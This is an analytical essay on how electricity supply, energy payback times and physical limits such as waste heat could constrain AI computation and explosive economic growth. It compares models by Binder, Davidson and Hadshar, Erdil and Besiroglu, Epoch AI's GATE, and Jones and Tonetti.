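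AI's average draw of 30 GW implies about 43 GW of capacity at 70% use. Doubling that capacity in 2027 would cost $1.9 trillion, and doubling it again in 2028 would cost $3.9 trillion, as much as the IEA expects companies to invest in all data centres from 2026 to 2030. Growth of 100% a year could therefore last only a year or two unless AI companies' revenue grew just as fast, or lenders expected it to.

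Patel and Dean's two scenarios show how much depends on this. In one, investment growth collapses around 2029 and later settles at 5% a year. In the other, AI automates so much work that the economy grows by 30% in 2035, and in 2036 AI draws twice as much power as the United States now generates. Even in that second scenario, AI's power demand would need to grow by only about 43% a year from today's level.

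### Whether power already holds back American AI

Those who think so can point out that developers are installing up to 70% more gas generation than they need, which they wouldn't do if they could simply connect to the grid. American electricity use is growing by only about 2% a year, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). That is about 10 GW of average power, and another year of 50% growth in American AI would take 7.5 GW of it. EPRI thinks the grid can support the growth in data centres but calls timing a major challenge, because power plants and transmission lines take much longer to build than data centres.

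Patel and Dean argue that data-centre companies can shorten these delays by paying more. Power generation accounts for only about 7% of a data centre's cost. The three largest turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion for roughly 100 GW of turbines over five years. If data-centre companies paid twice that to get the turbines sooner, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the makers' capital spending at the current rate. The extra cost would be worthwhile because expensive chips lose value every month they sit idle without power.

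Turbine makers have reason to hesitate before expanding, because they expanded for a boom in the early 2000s and nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed. A buyer can overcome that hesitation by paying for a new factory in advance, but the factory still takes time to build. Higher prices would therefore do more to relieve shortages in 2030 than in 2027.

More flexible data centres could help sooner. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study which found that the American grid could serve another 76 GW if data centres cut their use for about 22 hours a year, when other demand is highest. That is about five times what American AI draws now, although the spare capacity isn't always where developers want to build.

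Rising memory prices suggest that chip supply limits AI's total computing in 2026 more than power does. If buyers lacked the power to run new processors, they would stop bidding up the price of memory. This evidence isn't conclusive for the United States, because some of those buyers are elsewhere and others may be stockpiling. Power clearly determines where many American data centers are built and when they open. It could also become the main limit on total computing by the end of the decade, since memory makers can build a factory in two years but a turbine ordered today may not arrive until 2031.

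The order is reversed in China. Chinese electricity demand is on course to grow by 5.5% in 2026, or about 580 TWh, which is more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. The IEA expected China's data centres to add 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030, equal to less than four months of demand growth at the 2026 rate. China also makes about 1,000 GW of solar panels a year, compared with 20 GW in the United States, and its state grid company can build power lines where new data centres need them.

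Extra electricity does little for Chinese AI at the moment because China is short of chips. Patel and Dean cite a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the country would ship fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025, because its manufacturers couldn't make enough high-bandwidth memory. Chinese officials have also warned against building too many data centres, and developers have cancelled a large number of projects. But companies replace AI chips about every three years, so an early American lead in hardware won't last long. If Chinese chip makers catch up in the 2030s, China will be able to expand for longer because its grid is growing faster.

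## How fast the energy supply itself could grow

The power AI could use in a given year depends on how much energy supply people can build by then, which may be far below the ultimate limit. GATE's heat cap of 1.6e15 watts is 80 times present energy use. If energy supply grows by 3% a year, it will only double by 2050, and the cap will not limit AI then. If supply grows by 30% a year, it will reach the cap in the early 2040s.

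### Observed growth

| Supply | Yearly growth | Average power added in a year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World primary energy, recent average | 2% | 400 GW | 35 years |
| World electricity, 2025 | 2.7% | 98 GW | 26 years |
| Chinese electricity, 2026 forecast | 5.5% | 66 GW | 13 years |
| World solar electricity, 2025 | 30% | 74 GW | 2.6 years |

At its present pace, China adds as much output as the whole American grid about every eight years. It grew faster between 2000 and 2010, when its generation tripled. That is about 12% a year, probably the fastest sustained growth of any very large grid.

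Solar power is growing much faster than total supply, but it still provides only about 9% of the world's electricity. Its growth rate will fall unless installers keep adding more each year than the year before. If solar generation rose by 650 TWh every year, as it did in 2025, growth would slow to 23% in 2026 and 7% by 2036.

### The limit set by energy payback

Building a power source takes energy for mining, smelting, manufacturing and transport. The energy payback time is how long the source takes to deliver as much energy as its construction used. Today's silicon panels have a payback time of about a year on a large solar farm, so one gigawatt of them delivers enough energy in that time to build another gigawatt.

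If builders put all the output straight into new panels, supply compounds:

> power after t years = starting power × e^(t ÷ payback time)

The growth rate is 1 divided by the payback time, and supply doubles in 0.69 times the payback time (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Doubling takes less than the payback time because the first new panels supply energy to build later ones. With a payback time of one year, supply doubles in a little over eight months. If people use half the output for other things, the growth rate halves and doubling takes nearly 17 months.

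These are continuous growth rates, not yearly percentages. A rate of 1 per year multiplies supply by 2.7 in a year, while doubling every year corresponds to a rate of 0.69. If panels last 25 years, wear lowers the rate by 1/25, or 0.04.

Published energy payback times follow different conventions. Many analysts credit a solar panel with the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which makes the payback look up to three times as fast. A growth limit for an economy that runs on electricity should count only the electricity the panel delivers.

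Solar power is growing much more slowly than its payback limit allows. Growth of 30% a year is a continuous rate of 0.26, so making the new panels takes only about a quarter as much energy as existing panels produce. Something else must be limiting solar's growth, such as demand, finance or grid connections.

### Binder's estimate for an automated economy

Expanding the power supply also requires steel, machinery and workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), extends the payback calculation to the whole economy. It estimates how fast industry could grow if AI and robots did all the work.

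Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. One entry might give the electricity a smelter uses per dollar of aluminium. Binder combines these tables with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of industries that can all expand together at the fastest rate when they reinvest everything they make. In the first version of Binder's calculation, labour is free, so growth depends only on how quickly equipment can produce more equipment.

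Each row of the table adds one more cost or delay to those above it. The growth rates are continuous, with doubling times in brackets.

| What the estimate includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run around the clock, with maintenance stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
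| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| Some output going to consumers | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

The second row assumes robots that cost $30,000 each and AI that needs 1e15 FLOP/s to match a person. In the series with factories running around the clock, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips reduces the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. This is a larger effect than Binder (2026) suggests in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, where he writes that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. Costs could well be higher than the central estimate, because it assumes chips run at their full peak speed, while large training clusters have averaged about a fifth of theirs.

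Energy is the slowest part of this economy to reproduce. If solar farms replaced fossil fuels, the power sector would take 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, including everything in its supply chain. Machine-tool makers would take about a month and steelmakers less than three weeks. At the prices Binder expects in 2030, an economy running on solar power with four-hour batteries would grow at a rate of 0.45 per year, and one running on nuclear power at 0.50, so either would double in about a year and a half.

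These rates apply to an economy already rebuilt for growth, in which machinery makes up 17% of output instead of today's 1%. Starting from the present American economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and double again in another two. The annual growth rates, 19% and then 41%, are both higher than China managed in the 2000s.

Cheap labour would also change which production methods are best. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers but less machinery than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore allows a choice among American methods from five years between 1947 and 2017. It also removes offices and other things that only human workers need, brings average factories closer to the best ones, and allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With these changes, the modelled economy doubles in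 four to eight months. Binder is most confident about removing the offices, while the gains from cheaper equipment depend on rough engineering guesses.

### A solar system that repays its energy in days

Binder also looks for the shortest payback time that engineers could achieve on Earth without speculative nanotechnology. He proposes a plastic film that robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, generate the power. The film weighs 100 grams per square metre and lasts a year. This short life matters little in an economy that doubles every few months, because most of the energy supply at any time would have been built recently.

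At a sunny site, the film produces an average of 40 watts per square metre:

> 200 W of sunlight × 25% efficiency × 80% left after losses = 40 W
>
> payback time = 4.1 million joules ÷ 40 W = 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

Cables and power converters raise the payback time to 1.7 days, the lowest of his estimates for a complete system using today's manufacturing processes. That system supplies power only in daylight and only where it is generated. Storing power for the night and sending it 1,000 km raises the payback time to about 10 days, which would let supply double in a week.

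Thermodynamics limits how much further the payback time could fall, because turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. If every material in the system were made with its minimum energy, the 10-day payback would fall to 3.4 days and the 1.7-day payback to about 10 hours. Storage has a related limit, because the strength of chemical bonds determines both how much energy a battery material can hold and how much is needed to make it. Binder's batteries avoid most of this manufacturing energy by using iron ore, which needs little processing.

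Factories also take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy can't spread that energy over decades of production. When Binder includes the factories and the time needed to build them and process materials, the system with storage and transmission doubles in 16 days. With up to 12 days of transport and waiting added at every step of the supply chain, the doubling time for all his designs stays between ten days and a month.

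A forecast based on the film is much less certain than one based on the input-output tables. Manufacturers don't yet make the film's perovskite cells at scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Robots and computer chips also have longer supply chains than solar film, and Binder accepts that they could hold growth back even if energy did not.

Delays matter more as payback times get shorter. If the energy that goes into a new plant brings no return until the plant opens, the growth rate is lower on both sides of this equation:

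> growth rate = e^(−growth rate × delay) ÷ payback time

The delay here is the average wait, about half the construction time if builders use energy at a steady rate. The table gives doubling times.

| Solar system | All output reinvested, no delay | Half reinvested, no delay | All reinvested, six-month delay | All reinvested, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present panels, one-year payback | 8 months | 17 months | 12 months | 20 months |
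| Film with storage and transmission, 10-day payback | 7 days | 14 days | 2 months | 5 months |

With a six-month construction delay, supply doubles only six times as fast when panels take one thirty-fifth as long to generate the energy used to make them. Once that takes only days, faster construction would help much more than lighter panels.

### Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described a similar process a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They define an industrial explosion as a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace those workers, and eventually microscopic machines could build things even faster.

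Davidson and Hadshar use American manufacturing data to estimate the initial speed of the robot stage. In 2022, manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so factories could produce their own value in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the doubling time, although the stock would double in 1.4 years if output were continuously reinvested. They expect better management by AI to speed up production two- to fourfold, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

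Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be expensive, which lengthens the doubling time to one or two years. Using cheap AI labour to design and manage production could shorten it to about a year. They put less weight on this method.

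The agreement with Binder is only weak confirmation, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting their first method. Both calculations also rely on American government data about the value of factories and equipment.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper. In related industries, costs have typically halved after one to ten doublings of production. For robots, they expect this to take one to five doublings, and halving the cost would double the growth rate. They think the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but unlike robots, they don't require steel or computer chips.

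### Objections and replies

#### Minerals and land

Rapid growth would use up the best ores and oil fields first. Binder argues that even much higher mining costs would do little to slow the economy, because mining is only about 1% of output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports this for metals, estimating that realistic increases in mining costs would reduce a growth rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02.

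Oil is a bigger problem. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building five times today's stock of factories, buildings and machines with present methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, but only about 1,500 billion remain. One reader points out that chemical plants can make oil from coal or natural gas, and Binder agrees that substitutes exist. Burning much more coal would damage the climate, so the economy would more likely electrify and take about a year and a half to double.

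Binder's solar film would create new shortages. At 1e14 watts, it would need more iodine and caesium than the world's known reserves contain, though seawater holds plenty of iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. By Binder's figures, the system would need all 1.5 billion tonnes of the world's copper resources by 1.7e15 watts, when panels would cover just over a quarter of the land, although he writes that copper would become a constraint only after they covered most of it. This power level is almost exactly GATE's heat cap, so copper and heat would become limits at about the same point. Aluminium could replace copper in many cables and motors.

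If builders used solar farms like today's, land would limit growth more than either metal. At 15 watts per square metre, these farms would need about 70% of all land to supply 1.6e15 watts, compared with 27% for the film. Opposition to this land use might come late, because if supply doubles every year, panels cover only a quarter of the final area two years before growth ends and half of it one year before.

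#### Permits and construction time

Power plants often wait years for permits and grid connections. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* forecasts that gas turbines and engines will meet most new American electricity demand from AI over the next two to five years, and that new nuclear plants and long transmission lines will be feasible in five to ten. Binder's faster estimates assume that AI removes all regulatory delay and builds as fast as the quickest projects so far. Those construction times are plausible, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but governments and neighbours could still delay permits however quickly robots work.

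Growth could still be fast despite long delays. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an average two-year wait for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, which still means doubling in 1.4 years. The payback equation gives a similar result for power alone. Solar panels with a one-year payback and an average delay of five years could still grow by 30% a year if all their output went into building more panels.

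Governments could also refuse to allow the build-out. Binder argues that it would then move to another state or country, because the profits and military advantages would be so large. This is a good reason to doubt that one country could stop an industrial explosion. If a country with 1% of the world's industry doubled its industry every year and the others did not grow, it could match the rest of the world in about seven years. But it would need access to chips, machine tools and raw materials from the start, and the countries that supply them could refuse to sell. Political systems may also differ in how fast they can build, and Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage.

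#### Storage, chips and the assumption of full automation

The reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* who suggested making oil from coal or gas also objects that four hours of batteries can't make solar power reliable. Binder agrees. Solar power's growth rate of 0.45 is therefore too high for an economy that needs electricity all night. His solar film includes enough storage for a night, but not for a cloudy week. The estimate for nuclear power doesn't have this weakness, although reactors take a long time to build.

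Chip production might be slower to expand than power. Binder answers that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. This reply is incomplete, because a cheap component can still delay the whole expansion if only a few factories can make it. Another reader, who raised the problem, notes that chipmaking is a complex industry with long lead times and would have to expand enormously, and suggests the shortage might not appear until after several doublings.

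The most basic objection is to the starting assumption that machines can do all the work. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder calculates what would follow from full automation, and in August 2026 he judged that current AI systems were not close to it. Full automation would make much faster growth in energy supply possible, but his calculations don't show when full automation will happen.

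### How long energy use would take to reach the heat limit

The table starts from today's 2e13 watts of primary energy and covers three possible heat limits.

| Heat limit | Multiple of present energy use | At 3% a year | At 30% a year | At 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C of extra warming, all new heat (6e14 W) | 30 | 115 years | 13 years | 5 years |
| GATE's cap (1.6e15 W) | 80 | 148 years | 17 years | 6.3 years |
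| Shulman's lower solar figure (1e16 W) | 500 | 210 years | 24 years | 9 years |

If energy use grew 3% a year, it wouldn't reach any of these limits this century. At 30% a year, it would reach all of them by about 2050, with only eleven years between the first and the last. The growth rate therefore matters much more than the precise heat limit for estimates of AI computation in the 2040s or 2050s.

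Steady growth of 100% a year is too fast for the early years of Binder's scenario. If world energy supply followed his path for American electricity, it would take four years to double, two more to double again, and about a year and a half for each doubling after that. It would reach GATE's cap about 12 years after full automation.

Falling robot costs could shorten the time energy use takes to reach GATE's cap, which is 6.3 doublings away. If each doubling takes a year at first, energy use would reach the cap in 6.3 years even if costs stopped falling, so rapid growth doesn't depend on the learning rates holding. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every few doublings. Energy use would then reach the cap in 5.7 years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, 4.6 years if it doubled after every three, and two years if it doubled after each one.

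## Using the bound in arguments about explosive growth

Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by at least 30% a year, about ten times the typical rate. Erdil and Besiroglu require only one year in which output is more than 30% above its previous maximum, which excludes recoveries from a crash. An economy could therefore grow explosively by their definition and reach a physical limit a few years later.

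### Labour that investment can increase

Economists call an input accumulable if investment can increase it, as when a firm reinvests its profits in more machines. Human labour is the most important input that isn't accumulable. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to do most human work would make labour accumulable, because investors could build data centres to run AI workers, and the workers' output would pay for more data centres.

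Research can make this feedback stronger. In a simplified version of their first model,

> output = technology × (accumulable inputs)^d

The exponent d measures returns to scale. If d is 1, doubling the inputs doubles output at a given level of technology. A larger economy also does more research. Because ideas get harder to find, doubling research eventually improves technology by only about 25%, according to the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu use. Output then rises 2.5-fold, more than the inputs, so growth accelerates. If d is 0.68, doubling the inputs raises output by only 60% before technology improves and twofold afterward, which just matches the inputs. Growth therefore accelerates only if d is above 0.68, a threshold Erdil and Besiroglu consider well below existing estimates of returns to scale.

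They also find some support in history. For most of the past, more output allowed a larger population, and growth slowly accelerated. In the twentieth century, population growth slowed and output growth stopped accelerating. This history fits the theory, but it also fits explanations based on culture and institutions, which they accept may matter too.

Their second model leaves out new ideas and considers only the cost of adding workers. Output grows by more than 30% a year if

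> cost of building one AI worker < $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough. Replacing equipment that wears out at 30% a year would raise the required share to 40%, an investment rate some East Asian countries have reached. If a worker needed 1e16 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output.

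The $15,000 figure is too low because it is based on four times the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. In late 2026, an AI worker that needs 1e15 FLOP/s draws about a kilowatt on new hardware, and an advanced AI data centre costs around $45,000 per kilowatt. At that cost, the economy would have to invest 43% of its output even if nothing wore out. Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would bring the cost down to $15,000 in about four years. In the model, explosive growth is therefore plausible once hardware is somewhat cheaper than today's, provided that AI can do the work.

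This calculation includes electricity only as a price. Erdil and Besiroglu allow $30,000 per chip for three years of power, about seven times the cost of powering an H100 and its share of the cooling at typical American prices. Higher electricity prices would therefore hardly affect their conclusion. But the model assumes that anyone who can pay for electricity can get it, so it leaves out a shortage of power plants, which would affect the conclusion.

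### How long the room for expansion lasts

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections and rate how likely each is to block explosive growth. They rate fundamental physical limits "very unlikely" to do so (a 1–10% chance on their scale). They rate the broader objection, that people can't expand energy, land or capital quickly enough, "unlikely" (10–33%). An electricity shortage falls under this broader objection, so citing the rating for physical limits understates their concern about it.

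They answer both objections by arguing that the economy has a lot of room to grow. They estimate that energy use could rise about 1,000-fold, which is reasonable although their inputs contain errors. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for nearly 100-fold growth. If output grows by 30% a year and needs proportionally more resources, room for 100-fold expansion lasts 18 years and room for 1,000-fold expansion lasts 26. New waste heat would add 1 °C of warming after 13 years, but even that is long enough for explosive growth to begin.

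The periods could be longer if output grew faster than energy use. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year and energy use by about 2%. If the same relationship held at higher growth rates, a 100-fold increase in energy would support a 1,000-fold increase in output. But the relationship comes from a period in which much of the growth was in services, and an economy building many factories and robots might need more energy per dollar of output.

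Physical limits would rule out a century of explosive growth on Earth. At 30% a year, economic output would grow 250-billion-fold in 100 years. If energy use grew in proportion, the economy would need about 1% of the Sun's total power output.

Present hardware is a much tighter constraint than physics. If AI added nine workers for each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who now work, about 7 billion AI systems could supply the added hours of labor, because computers can run all year. At a kilowatt each, they would draw 7,000 GW, over twice the world's electricity consumption. On mature CMOS chips that need 1.25 watts per system, they would draw 9 GW, less than a third of what AI uses today. Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore right that physics is very unlikely to prevent a burst of explosive growth, but a shortage of electricity could still delay one until chips improve or power companies build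 more plants.

### How GATE represents the limit

Epoch AI's growth model, GATE, has a physical limit built into it. The model first calculates how much computing hardware people have built, and then reduces it to a usable amount:

> usable compute = Q ÷ (1 + Q ÷ C_L)

Q is the computation the hardware could perform in a year, and C_L is the cap, which GATE bases on waste heat and a limit on chip efficiency. The reduction is negligible at first and becomes severe near the cap.

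| Hardware built, as a multiple of the cap | Usable compute, as a share of the cap | Share of each added unit that is usable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.8% |

Epoch AI chose the curve because its shape conveniently stops hardware from growing without limit, rather than from evidence about how data centres would behave as the planet warmed. The cap also applies only to raw operations. Software improvements multiply the usable amount of computation, so AI can keep getting more productive until software reaches its own limit.

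GATE's main weakness here is that it doesn't treat energy as a separate input, so energy can't run short in the model before hardware nears the cap. At a millionth of the default cap, AI would perform 2e32 FLOP a year. On hardware that sustains 1e12 FLOP/J, this would take 6.3e12 watts, about twice the electricity the world now uses. Yet the formula would reduce usable compute by only one part in a million.

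The model does slow expansion in other ways. The cost of adding computing hardware rises more than in proportion to the speed of expansion, because chip factories are slow to build. Users can also include a fixed input, such as land or natural resources, which people can't increase:

> output = technology × labour^(1−α−μ) × capital^α × fixed input^μ

Labour here includes AI workers. If μ is 0.05 and both labour and capital grow 1,000-fold, output grows about 700-fold. A fixed input in this formula slows growth but never stops it, because enough labour and capital can compensate. Epoch AI names energy requirements and electricity supply as a promising extension of the model. Until that extension is added, GATE's growth paths assume that power plants and grid connections keep pace with the chips.

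### When more computation can't replace energy

The effects of a shortage depend on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, as in GATE's formula, an input's share of total costs stays the same however scarce it becomes. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce input's share of costs grows as it becomes scarcer.

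As energy's share of costs rises, returns to scale on all other inputs could fall to 0.68, Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for accelerating growth. Suppose energy starts at 5% of costs and its supply never grows. If the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is 1, returns on those inputs stay at 0.95 and growth keeps accelerating. If it is 0.5, energy's share reaches 32% once the other inputs have grown ninefold, returns fall to 0.68, and growth stops accelerating. If it is 0.2, growth stops accelerating before the other inputs have doubled.

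The next example concerns the energy that the physical economy needs for smelting, transport, farming and construction. Suppose computation grows 1,000-fold over 20 years while the energy available for physical production only doubles, and physical output grows in line with its energy supply. At an elasticity σ other than 1, the growth in output is

> output growth = [(1 − p) × 1,000^r + p × 2^r]^(1÷r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

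Here, p is physical production's initial share of costs. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes 1,000^(1−p) × 2^p. The table gives the total increase over 20 years, followed by the average yearly growth.

| Physical production's initial share of costs | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20-fold, 16% a year | 540-fold, 37% a year |
| 50% | 4-fold, 7% a year | 45-fold, 21% a year |

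Only one of the four cases averages growth of more than 30% a year. In the 4-fold case, even unlimited computation would add almost nothing to output, because physical production already limits nearly everything else. A tenfold increase in energy would raise output 20-fold.

The example leaves out improvements in energy efficiency, which would relax the limit. In a 2021 paper on natural resources and technical change, John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson found that American companies can hardly replace energy with other inputs in the short run, but that high prices lead them to develop energy-saving technology, as happened after the oil shocks of the 1970s. A low elasticity therefore describes the first few years of rapid growth better than it describes several decades. AI researchers might develop such technology faster, though companies would still need time to replace old machines.

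### The case that weak links keep growth slow

Many economists expect AI to speed up growth only gradually, for a reason that has little to do with energy. In a 2019 study, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. If a company needs both software and electricians, perfect software can't make up for a shortage of electricians. They also found that growth could explode if AI automated all production and research.

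Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, develop this argument with American data. They call essential tasks weak links and assume an elasticity of 0.3 between them. Their calculation of what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks is a good test of intuition:

> gain in output = [1 ÷ (1 − share of costs)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 1%. If machines could perform, without limit, cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

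Computers provide some evidence for complementarity. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If the elasticity were above 1, this increase in computing power should have raised that share. But people operate these computers, and AI that replaces the operator might behave differently.

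Jones and Tonetti also run two simulations of the future. In one, automation continues at the speed of the past 70 years, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the second result mainly shows that the model needs a physical limit.

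In his essay "Some Reasons Not to Expect a Growth Explosion", the philosopher Magnus Vinding points out that world economic growth peaked in the 1960s and has since slowed, although computers have become vastly more powerful. He also argues that many important technologies can't become orders of magnitude more efficient, which is true of the best iron and aluminium plants. Erdil and Besiroglu could answer the first point by noting that population growth slowed over the same period and that AI workers could replace the missing people. That reply doesn't address the second point, because adding workers doesn't lower the minimum energy needed to make a tonne of aluminium.

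Charles Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing rapidly, but argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that economic growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) finds his reasons strong. AI systems proved famous conjectures during 2026, which makes this view harder to hold about research, although mathematics, unlike much other work, needs no laboratories, factories or building sites.

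### How firm the weak-links forecast is

The slow simulation depends on how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimated this by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's yearly productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. A slower past rate would support even slower future growth, while a slightly faster one would support faster growth.

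Whether growth eventually explodes in their central case depends on a measure of feedback:

> feedback ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × yearly automation rate) ÷ 3%

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if the feedback is above 1, which requires an automation rate above 1.75%. The slow simulation starts at 1.7%, just short of this threshold, and the fast one at 4%. Even in the slow simulation, growth approaches 19% a year after a very long time. The model is therefore much better evidence for a slow start than for a permanent limit.

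Estimates of the gain from partial automation also depend on where displaced workers go. Suppose people must always do 5% of tasks and machines do the rest without limit. Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes the number of people doing the remaining tasks stays the same, and gives a 3.6-fold rise in output with an elasticity of 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an economy where people do every task and let them all move to the remaining 5%, which gives a 72-fold rise with the same elasticity. The true gain is probably between the two, because workers would need time to retrain and many have already left the tasks that machines do.

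Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to their different views of weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the weak-links argument but expects human tasks to stop being the weak links soon. The post predicts robots capable of general human work around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In the fastest scenario in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth is 13% by then. Rapid improvement on cognitive benchmarks supports the post's case, but it is much less certain that this progress will extend to tasks such as rewiring buildings or caring for dementia patients.

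Bayesian Investor also says that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This is true only if investment can quickly increase every remaining input. Bayesian Investor expects later limits to resemble limits on energy, and the elasticity would matter just as much for those. If robots could do every job but power plants took ten years to build, electricity would replace labour as the scarce input.

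### Recent models with explicit limits

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, assume that energy demand grows at a constant rate and calculate when it would reach each limit. Energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth after about 300 years at 3% growth, or 60 years at 15%, the rate they consider possible because of AI. Fusion would postpone the limit less than its enormous fuel supply suggests. By their formula, the heavy hydrogen in the oceans would last about 680 years at 3% growth and 150 years at 15%, but at 15%, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 60 to 70 years.

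Nachtrieb and Smith's 60-year figure is probably too short even on their own assumptions, because it applies AI's growth rate to all energy use from the start. If data centres' energy use alone grew by 15% a year from its 2024 level, it would take about 100 years to match the energy of the sunlight reaching Earth. They also take the growth in demand as given, so in their calculation higher energy prices don't reduce it and a shortage doesn't slow the investment that causes it. Their results show how long growth could continue at each rate, but not which rate would occur.

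*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a growth model with limited computation to examine whether people would still have work. All tasks share a total supply of computation. If that supply stays finite, people can keep some jobs because automating them would take too much of it. If the supply grows without limit, people keep essential work only if there is at least one physical task that no amount of computation can automate. An energy bound could therefore preserve human jobs even when machines are able to do them. Because the total supply possible on Earth is so large, however, those jobs would have to take an extraordinary amount of computation to automate.

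Energy could also slow the improvement of AI itself. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) adds a cost for producing and checking new ideas. This cost rises as ideas multiply, and the paper lists energy and thermodynamic limits among the possible reasons. Growth in knowledge can then accelerate, stay constant or shrink, depending on the balance between research and these costs. The model shows how an energy limit could weaken the feedback from research, but its cost term is too general to show how many power plants the economy would need.

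### Software gains that need no extra power

Developers could get more from a fixed supply of electricity by writing better software. Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Effective compute takes software efficiency into account, so a program that does the same work with half the operations doubles it. If the estimate is right, software has more room for improvement than either chips or the energy supply on Earth.

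Forethought starts with the roughly 1e24 FLOP that a person's brain performs during a lifetime of learning. It assumes that training GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP and, as a rough guess, that each of those operations would be as useful as one in a human brain. Human learning would then be 100,000 times, or five orders of magnitude, as efficient as GPT-6's training. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives on focused study and because evolution probably didn't find the best possible way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

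The first step depends on which training run is chosen for comparison. Sharma estimates that the largest run of 2026 used about 3e26 FLOP. With that figure, the gap with human learning is 2.5 orders of magnitude, and the total is 6.5 to 12.5. The four to ten orders of magnitude added for better data and algorithms are guesses about methods nobody has tried. Forethought describes its work as a rough note and warns that progress could slow long before any physical limit.

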